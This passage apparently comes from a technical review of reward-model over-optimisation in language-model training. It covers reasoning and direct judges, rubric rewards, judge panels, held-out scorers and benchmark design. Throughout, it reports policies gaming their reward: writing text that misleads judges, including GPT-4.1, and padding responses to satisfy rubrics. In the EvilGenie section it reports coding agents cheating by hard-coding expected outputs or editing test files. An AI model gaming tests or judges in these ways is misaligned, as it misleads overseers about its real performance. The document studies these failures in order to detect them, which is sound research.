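Every judge without reasoning led to over-optimisation. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. The researchers also tried KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against that judge, and the policies exploited the judge at every weight. Giving the judge the gold scorer's rubrics did not prevent the fall either.

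Policies trained against distilled reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again reached almost the maximum score from the training judge, but this time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. When the distilled judge had only 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores eventually declined.

The table compares the judges' agreement with the gold scorer on ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect, with what happened in training.

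| Judge | Agreement | Did gold scores fall behind? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | No |

A judge's agreement with the gold scorer poorly predicted whether policies would over-optimise against it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold scorer less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics did, and about as often as the undistilled 8-billion-parameter judge. Policies over-optimised against both larger judges.

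The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from the gold scorer. Policies exploited the version that wrote 43 tokens per verdict more severely than the one that wrote 200, and on average both judges' policies did worse than those trained with the full version, which wrote about 980. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model, prompted to reason but not trained as a judge, soon gave high scores to the policies trained against it, but their gold scores barely improved.

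The strongest of these policies got high gold scores by writing text that misled the judges. Their text also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in their training, when it acted as a judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. Rewriting the gold scorer's prompt to guard against this did not solve the problem.

The gold scores therefore rose despite a form of over-optimisation that the gold scorer could not detect. Distillation may have contributed, because a judge that copies the gold scorer's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, and a policy that finds one of them raises both scores. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b have the same developer, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well such text would work on judges from other companies.

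### Reasoning and direct verdicts in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues published the other study in October 2026. Their gold scorer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes, compared pairs of stories without reasoning. They used it to relabel about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, then trained direct judges and reasoning judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. They trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold scorer more often than the direct judge did.

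The policies learned from the judges' comparisons through online DPO, for about 460 steps. Every ten steps the researchers collected new stories, had the gold scorer compare stories from different policies and stages of training, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The next table shows how far the policy trained with the direct judge was ahead when each policy was at its best.

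| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead was 126 points, or a 67% chance of winning. Five intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the stored comparisons, and each row comes from one training run per judge, so repeating the training could change some results.

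Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, ending on average 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 points for policies trained with direct judges. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size shows ordinary over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

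Larger policies peaked in fewer steps. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made almost no difference to the KL divergence at the peak. The two results are compatible if larger policies reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps, but Raychev and colleagues' KL measurements are not reliable enough to check this.

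More training could make a judge a worse source of reward. One checkpoint of a reasoning judge agreed with the gold scorer on 79.2% of pairs and a later one agreed on 82.3%, but training against the earlier checkpoint produced a better policy.

Raychev and colleagues give a mathematical reason why accuracy alone cannot settle how well a judge trains a policy. For each pair of stories, let Δ measure how much more the policy has raised the better story's log-probability than the worse one's since the start of training. If the judge is right, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ), where β is a constant. If it is wrong, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). Taking gradients, which determine how the weights change, gives

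gradient with wrong verdict − gradient with right verdict = β·∇Δ.

The gradient ∇Δ differs from pair to pair, so two judges that are each wrong about 20% of pairs can push a policy in quite different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. The researchers did not measure these gradients, so this is only a possible explanation.

The evidence that direct judges do better also depends on the gold scorer being reliable. When the researchers had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy, it chose the direct judge policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would produce. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line. Someone reading several of them would probably mind the repetition, but the gold scorer is given only two stories at a time.

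### Why the results differ

Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone did poorly in both studies, but to different degrees. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, policies over-optimised against these judges much as they did against judges without reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the policies improved considerably but usually ended up worse than policies trained against direct judges.

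This kind of training rewards only the final verdict. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that a judge may therefore learn reasoning that works on familiar responses but fails on the unusual ones a policy learns to produce. This fits the finding that judges did better after imitating the gold scorer's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues could not train a judge that way because their own gold scorer writes no reasoning. When they trained a judge to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, it reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

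The results for direct judges are harder to reconcile. In one study, policies exploited every direct judge, but in the other, training with direct judges usually produced the better policies. The first study ran for more than twice as many steps, used GRPO instead of DPO, and covered general instructions instead of stories, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Whether the judge scored or compared responses is a less likely explanation, because Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a policy with a judge that compared responses without reasoning, and the policy exploited that judge too.

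In each study, the most successful judges were those most like the gold scorer. The first study's gold scorer reasons, and the best judges copied its reasoning. In the second study, the gold scorer and the best judges all answered directly, came from the same model family and were trained in the same way. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar stories, the direct judges and the gold scorer may fall back on preferences they share. If so, these experiments partly measure how closely a judge resembles the gold scorer. Testing both kinds of judge against both kinds of gold scorer, and against human readers, would help separate resemblance from reliability.

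### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

In mathematics, researchers can test the finished policy on problems with known answers, so they do not need a gold scorer. The evidence there is more favourable to judges that reason, including judges trained by reinforcement learning alone.

In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 problems whose answers are too complicated for a simple program to check. Their judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To train it, they had the policy answer problems, had gpt-oss-120b label each answer as right or wrong, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with the label. Neither the judge nor the policy saw a reference answer. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with different reward models.

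| Reward model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 35.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 36.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Generative | 43.4% |

The Skywork model leads the RewardBench 2 results described earlier, yet training against it raised accuracy by less than one point. A third scalar model lowered accuracy to 29.8%. The best judge has about four times as many parameters as the scalar models, so the comparison is uneven. But size cannot explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, an untrained copy of the policy, also beat them.

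Training the judge raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy at recognising correct solutions from about 70% to 81%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed at 57%, and a policy trained with it did slightly worse than one trained with its untrained version. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the large judge on answers from other models, its accuracy on such answers rose, but the policy did not benefit. Their successful judge was far larger than the policy and was trained on that policy's own answers. Neither was true of the judges that failed in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, which may be why reinforcement learning was enough here.

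On open-ended instructions, Whitehouse and colleagues tested only an untrained judge the same size as the policy. It matched or beat the scalar models on most measures, though one scalar model scored higher on creative writing (15.8% to 14.7%). These results are less persuasive than the mathematical ones because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 evaluated the responses, and policies misled GPT-4.1 in the earlier experiment.

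Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge, only one of which explained its verdicts, and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 29.7% before training. It rose to 33.5% with a judge that gave only a final verdict, 34.0% with one that also marked each step right or wrong, and 41.1% with one that explained its verdict on every step. Rewarding the policy for matching the known answers raised it to 38%.

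Policies exploited these judges even on problems with definite answers. Under one version of the reward, the policies earned perfect scores while their accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Under versions that gave credit for correct steps, they divided their solutions into steps differently but did not solve more problems. Rahman and colleagues got stable training by requiring a strict answer format and rewarding only the final verdict. They could detect these failures because the test problems had known answers, but developers can't make this check on most of the tasks for which they need a judge.

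### Rubric rewards in training

A rubric might be harder to exploit than a general request for a score, because it spells out what a good response contains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) proposed training with a separate rubric for each prompt. The judge can either check each criterion separately or give one overall score based on the whole rubric.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeated this recipe with five different judges, each giving an overall score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The untrained policy scored 0.257. After training, it scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Rubric rewards therefore helped with every judge, but the largest gain was about twice the smallest.

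Some of the policies also began to write much longer responses. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Only 4% of the untrained policy's responses reached the limit, compared with 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. That trained policy scored 0.208 on the subset, below the untrained policy's 0.266, although it had scored higher than the untrained policy on the full test, where the limit was eight times as long. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty more than halved the average response length without lowering the score.

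In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied how policies come to exploit rubric rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They checked the judges' verdicts with three newer models from different companies, which were not used in training.

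For each 25-step stretch of training, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three checking models. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

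HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score with the stronger judge was still rising at the end. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking? (2026)*, a small study of judges on mathematics problems, also reports that policies tended to exploit weaker judges from the same model family faster.

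The weak judge made about seven times as many false awards as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. For example, both gave full credit for criteria that a response had only partly met. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes come from the difficulty of checking rubrics, not from the peculiarities of one model. A panel of such judges would probably share many of these mistakes.

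The rubrics were also flawed, which even a perfectly accurate judge would not have fixed. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checking models to compare medical answers from the original policy with answers from the policy trained against the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

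The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore collect most of the points by adding material. The evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. It still suggests caution about using HealthBench to measure success, because 76% of its rubrics' weight also rewards inclusion.

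*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* points out that adding up points also lets easy criteria make up for important ones. In the earlier painkiller example, an answer that gives a dangerous dose but warns about alcohol and uses plain language scores 5 out of 10, the same as one that gets only the dose right. One remedy the paper considers is to group criteria so that an answer earns the points only if it meets them all. If the dose and the warning formed a single item worth 8 points, the dangerous answer would score 2. *Rubric Dropout (2026)* instead proposes hiding some criteria during training.

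### Training against several judges

The prompted-judge experiments described so far each trained a policy against a single judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also tried pairs of judges and found that simply averaging their scores was worse than using the better judge alone.

Their best method changes the average in two ways. First, it gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its score. Each judge's weight depends on the probabilities it assigns to the scores 1 to 5:

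w = 1/(1 + variance of those probabilities' scores).

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The first has an expected score of 4 and a weight of 1. The second has an expected score of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average is (1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

Second, the method ignores responses on which the judges disagree strongly (by more than 1.2 points in the medical experiment). It replaces the reward for such a response with its group's average reward, so GRPO makes the response neither more nor less likely. In the example, the judges differ by only one point, so the method would not ignore the response.

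The table gives the HealthBench scores.

| Judges | How the scores were combined | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Mean, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
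| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Mean, ignoring disagreements | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

The full method beat the best single judge by 0.025. GPT-4o-mini both trained the winning policy and graded the test answers, but the policy also came first when another company's model regraded them.

There are better reasons to doubt the size of the gain. The researchers chose the disagreement threshold using 1,000 prompts from the test, and scores on those prompts changed erratically with the threshold. They were 0.314 with no responses ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Ignoring 2% of responses is very unlikely to lower the score by 0.041, so much of this variation is probably due to chance differences between training runs. The published intervals for HealthBench do not include such differences.

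On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the researchers repeated each training run five times. The full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*EvoLM (2026)*, which describes a system in which a language model's rubrics develop along with the model, gives further evidence against plain averaging. The paper combined five judges, each with 4 billion parameters or fewer, in several ways and found that adding judges did not improve the training signal. Averaging did especially badly, which the paper attributes to the judges using their scales differently. Of the combined rewards, one that penalised disagreement between judges produced the best policy. Panels of stronger judges might behave differently.

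Both studies suggest that a panel's disagreements are more useful than its average. But ignoring responses on which the judges disagree is a weak defence against a policy that has learned to exploit one judge. The method of Liu, Harrington and colleagues stops rewarding these responses but does not discourage them, whereas the penalties used with trained reward models push the policy away from them. The researchers also warn that their method discards cases in which only one judge flags a safety problem. It cannot help with errors that both judges share, which Afrin and Shihab showed cause no disagreement.

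Rewarding agreement directly can be worse. In one mathematics experiment, Rahman and colleagues had the policy write 16 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. For about 150 steps this worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Then accuracy collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

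## Detecting over-optimisation with a held-out scorer

When a policy exploits its reward model, the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong. A held-out scorer, which is not used in training, gives the developer something to compare the reward with. A scorer that is too slow or expensive for training can still serve this purpose, but it must not make the same mistakes as the reward model.

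### Two reward models from one dataset

The split-data experiment that Lambert reproduces comes from a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the experiment used one reward model for training and another only for measurement, and their scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

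Some simple algebra shows what this gap measures. Let q be a response's true quality, s the error that both models make, and u₁ and u₂ the errors that only one of them makes:

training score = q + s + u₁

held-out score = q + s + u₂

The gap between the training score and the held-out score is u₁ − u₂, where u₁ is the error specific to the training reward model and u₂ is the error specific to the held-out scorer. Training pushes up u₁, along with everything else that raises the training score, but it doesn't specifically push up u₂. A growing gap therefore means that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the reward model it is trained on.

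Real improvement (q) and error shared by both scorers (s) raise both scores equally, so they cancel out of the gap between the scores. Suppose the training score rises by three points and the held-out score by two. About one point of the training score's gain then comes from exploiting error that the held-out scorer doesn't share. The other two points could be all real improvement, or half a point of improvement and 1.5 points of shared error.

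The two reward models in the Anthropic experiment may have shared considerable error. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both started from language models trained on the same text, so the gap between their scores may understate how much the policy was exploiting its reward.

A developer with several reward models can also track how closely they agree. During training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Part of the fall could be harmless, because five summaries of nearly equal quality are harder to rank. Still, it shows that agreement on ordinary test data is a poor predictor of agreement later in training.

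### Accuracy and independence

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two kinds of held-out scorer. One was a reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train policies, but larger than any of them. It predicted 79.5% of human choices between Reddit summaries, while the 3-billion-parameter reward models used in training averaged 71.4%. The other was PaLM 2-Large, a Google language model that was prompted to act as a judge and had not seen the preference data. Because it was expensive to run, the researchers used it only to check policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

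Both scorers rated policies trained against ensembles above those trained against single models. But the prompted judge detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did. Under the judge, win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a scorer trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate a policy's quality. This happened even though the scorer was larger and more accurate on ordinary responses, presumably because it had learned some of the same biases from the same labels.

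Besides their exposure to the preference data, the two scorers differed in pretraining, and PaLM 2 compared responses instead of scoring them. For assistant replies, the policy was also a small PaLM 2 model. Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to be lenient towards models that resemble them, so this relationship would more likely have hidden a decline than created one. But because both scorers are models, comparing their results alone cannot show which was closer to human judgement.

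### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of training

A held-out scorer detects a failure only after the developer has paid for the training run. Testing the reward model on a benchmark beforehand is far cheaper, but it is useful only if benchmark accuracy predicts how good the trained policy will be.

The most direct test used human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine well-regarded reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 responses from the starting policy to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers turned the scores into preference pairs for DPO. They then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

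The starting policy was rated 1,178. The best trained policy was rated 1,216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting policy. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced policies rated slightly below the starting policy, although the differences were within the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy rated 1,204, while the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family produced one rated 1,173.

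Scores on RewardBench, the leading benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on individual human votes from Chatbot Arena was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's skill at ranking 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value, which fits the earlier distinction between ranking whole models and choosing among responses to one prompt.

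A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance did, with a correlation reaching 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area, so strength elsewhere doesn't compensate.

A correlation of 0.77 from nine models is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark's votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so both reflect the tastes of its users. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the predictive power of human votes fell slightly, while that of tests with objectively correct answers did not change. The policies also learned from a fixed set of responses, which gave them little opportunity to search for exploits, so different qualities in a reward model might matter under reinforcement learning.

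Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model as the gold scorer with each of the other nine as a proxy, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold score from optimising a policy against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the gold scorer directly.

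The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. This setting should favour accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed mainly in random label noise. Accuracy would probably predict policy quality less well for reward models with different systematic biases.

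Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply if a proxy's errors were pure noise. Assume that true scores and noise both follow normal distributions, and let d be the average gain in true score for each point gained on the proxy. They give the relationship as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

A proxy with 75% accuracy has d = 0.5, so half of any gain in its score is a gain in the true score. At 90% accuracy, the share is about 90%. Under these assumptions, the true score never falls, however hard the policy optimises the proxy. In the experiments, however, the gold score hardly fell with one gold scorer but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even at similar accuracy, so accuracy alone was not enough to predict whether the gold score would fall.

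One explanation is that benchmarks test reward models on the wrong responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that a reward model scores only the current policy's responses during policy training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses may be misleading. But when Wen and colleagues built test sets from the starting policy's own responses, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The starting policy's responses may not be a good substitute for an optimised policy's.

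The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive tests measured whether the proxy could distinguish very good responses from middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, the most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones.

### Benchmarks designed to predict over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation directly and then looked for a cheaper benchmark that predicts it. They fitted curves to the proxy and gold scores under best-of-n sampling, using the formula of Gao and colleagues, and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

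γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve.

A γ of zero means the proxy and gold scores rise together. In the earlier made-up example, the gold score was d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If the proxy score is d, then γ is 0.5 when measured up to d = 2, where the gold score peaks, and 2.0 when measured up to d = 4, where the gold score has fallen back to zero.

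The researchers measured γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, using answer correctness as the gold score. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in policy performance after PPO. But measuring it required each reward model to score 1,024 solutions per problem, or more than 500,000 solutions per model.

They therefore tried 16 benchmark designs. The table shows how much of the variation in γ some of these designs explained for one of the two policies.

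| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| The same one, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% |
| The same one, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 82% |
| The same one, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 94% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 94% |

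RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the right one by its length or style. The better designs removed this clue and used wrong solutions from many models, which covers more of the mistakes a policy might make.

A benchmark can predict γ well but training results less well. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in γ and 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. Kim, Kang and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. Their evidence covers only mathematics, where correctness is easy to define.

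Later work supports using benchmarks to rule out bad reward models rather than to pick the best one. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good guide to performance in best-of-n sampling, but is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in reinforcement learning. They recommend applying the method that produced a high-scoring reward model in one's own training setup instead of downloading the model. The 2026 training experiments with prompted judges support the same caution.

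### Estimating the result without training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose theorem on growing ensembles appeared earlier, propose a test that estimates how a reward model would change a policy without training one. It relies on the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy score and λ the weight of the penalty. A developer can therefore sample responses from the starting policy and reweight them instead of training:

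weight w = e^(r/λ) / average of e^(r/λ)

change in gold score = average of (w × gold score) − average gold score

Because the weights average one, the change equals the covariance between the weights and the gold scores. A proxy improves the policy if the responses it favours have above-average gold scores.

Take a policy that gives four responses with equal probability, and two proxies, A and B, with λ = 1:

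| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy A's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability after optimising A | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |
| Proxy B's score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability after optimising B | 7% | 20% | 53% | 20% |

The starting policy's average gold score is 0.75. Optimising proxy A lowers it by 0.19 to 0.56, because A greatly overrates response 4. Proxy B overrates the same response by only one point, and optimising it raises the average by 0.52 to 1.27. Optimising the gold score itself would raise the average by 0.70, so B achieves about three quarters of the possible gain.

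The size of the error matters as well as the ranking. If A gave response 4 a score of 2.1 instead of 3, it would rank the four responses in the same order, so its accuracy on a benchmark that counts correct pairs would stay the same. But the change in gold score would be +0.16 instead of −0.19.

The same samples can also show how much optimisation a proxy tolerates:

| KL weight λ | Change with proxy A | Change with proxy B |
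|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | +0.26 |
| 1 | −0.19 | +0.52 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.91 |

With proxy A, a strong penalty allows a tiny improvement and a weaker one makes the policy worse, which is the usual pattern of over-optimisation. The developer needs to collect the responses and their gold scores only once, and can then test any number of proxies and KL weights on them. (The paper's formula for estimating the change from samples mixes up the proxy and gold scores, so a developer should work from the theorem instead.)

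In the paper's experiments on summaries and safety, such estimates usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Those experiments used one reward model as both the proxy and the gold scorer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using the method to choose between reward models but did not test how well it works for that purpose.

Its main weakness is that it can only reweight responses that appear in the sample. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of useless response once in 10,000 attempts, and the proxy scores it three points above everything else. At λ = 0.2, such responses would make up more than 99% of the optimal policy's output, yet a sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates converge slowly when λ is small, which is also when over-optimisation is most likely.

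The formula also describes an ideal policy. In the paper's experiments, PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained much less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close, so the estimate is likely to be more accurate for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. For either, a bad result is good evidence against a proxy, but the estimate can miss exploits too rare to appear in the sample.

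### Stress tests

Researchers can also look for scoring errors directly with an evaluator stress test, in which they change a feature of a response that should not affect its quality and check whether the score changes. Afrin and Shihab describe a version by Akter and colleagues (2026), who use controlled changes to separate a scorer's sensitivity to exploitable features from its response to better content.

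Suppose training raises a policy's average score from 5 to 8. A developer rewrites the new responses as plain paragraphs, keeping every statement, and the average falls to 6. Two of the three points then came from formatting. This test requires no gold scorer, because the content is the same in both versions. Someone still has to check that the rewriting preserved the content, especially if a language model did it.

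Prompted judges can also be tested by changing their instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests judges that assess the safety of AI agents by altering the rubric instead of the response. The paper proposes that benchmarks publish a short "Judge Card" reporting how accurate a judge is and how stable its verdicts are. Accuracy measured under one wording of a rubric is of little use to a developer if the judge's verdicts change under another.

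A stress test finds only errors that somebody thought to test for. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, for example, nothing in the preference data suggested that list formatting needed testing. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that auditing both the judge and the starting policy before training can help predict which of the judge's known errors the policy will exploit first.

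### Choosing a scorer that does not share the error

Comparing a reward model with a gold or held-out scorer fails if both make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so the check has to use information that the reward model lacks. The table gives a rough guide to what information different checks add.

| Check | Can reveal | Is likely to miss |
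|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the other half of the data | Errors due to chance in the data or in training | Biases in the labels and in the pretrained model |
| Larger reward model trained on the same data | Errors due to the small model's limited ability | Biases in the labels |
| Prompted judge from another developer | Biases peculiar to the preference data | Errors common to language models |
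| Exact check, such as a known answer | Any failure of the property it checks | Everything else about the response |
| Human ratings | Responses that people dislike or find useless | Errors that people cannot spot without research |

A prompted judge with no role in training is still only a partial safeguard, because the text that fooled Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold scorer also fooled GPT-4.1.

Two imperfect references can be better than one. Afrin and Shihab had shown that noise in a reference looks like an error shared by the whole panel, and they also give a correction. If e is the panel's error and η₁ and η₂ are the errors of two references, comparing the panel with each reference gives the differences e − η₁ and e − η₂. When e, η₁ and η₂ are all independent,

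covariance of the two differences = variance of e.

If the panel error e and each reference's error all have a variance of 0.5, using one reference would give a panel error variance of 1.0, twice the real figure. The covariance gives the correct 0.5. But if the references share errors, the estimate will include them. The researchers therefore recommend pairing references that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge, instead of two similar language models.

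Exact checks can also miss cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into the program or editing the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with a language-model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited files, and compared these methods with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. A judge can recognise cheating by reading the program, whereas a test checks only the program's output. However, the benchmark tested existing agents, and a policy trained to satisfy the judge might learn to disguise its cheating.

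A held-out scorer can also lose its independence when a developer uses it to choose between versions of a policy. Someone who saves 50 versions and releases the one with the highest held-out score is running best-of-50 selection on that scorer, and will tend to pick a version whose score is too high. A final check on the chosen version should therefore use fresh prompts and, if possible, another scorer.

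Developers most need exact checks or human ratings when the reward model and the held-out scorer were trained on the same labels, or when one was trained to imitate the other. They also need them when responses change in ways that neither scorer penalises, such as doubling in length or repeating the same opening. Exact checks suit anything with a definite answer, including facts and figures in an open-ended response. They take little compute, so a developer can run them throughout training.

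Human ratings are expensive, so developers have to use them selectively. With 400 comparisons between a trained policy and its starting policy, the margin of error on the win rate is about five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a policy that people prefer 60% of the time from one that is no better than the starting policy, but not to choose between versions a point or two apart. Raters also need time and sources to check facts. Otherwise they may reward the same confident but false details as the reward model.
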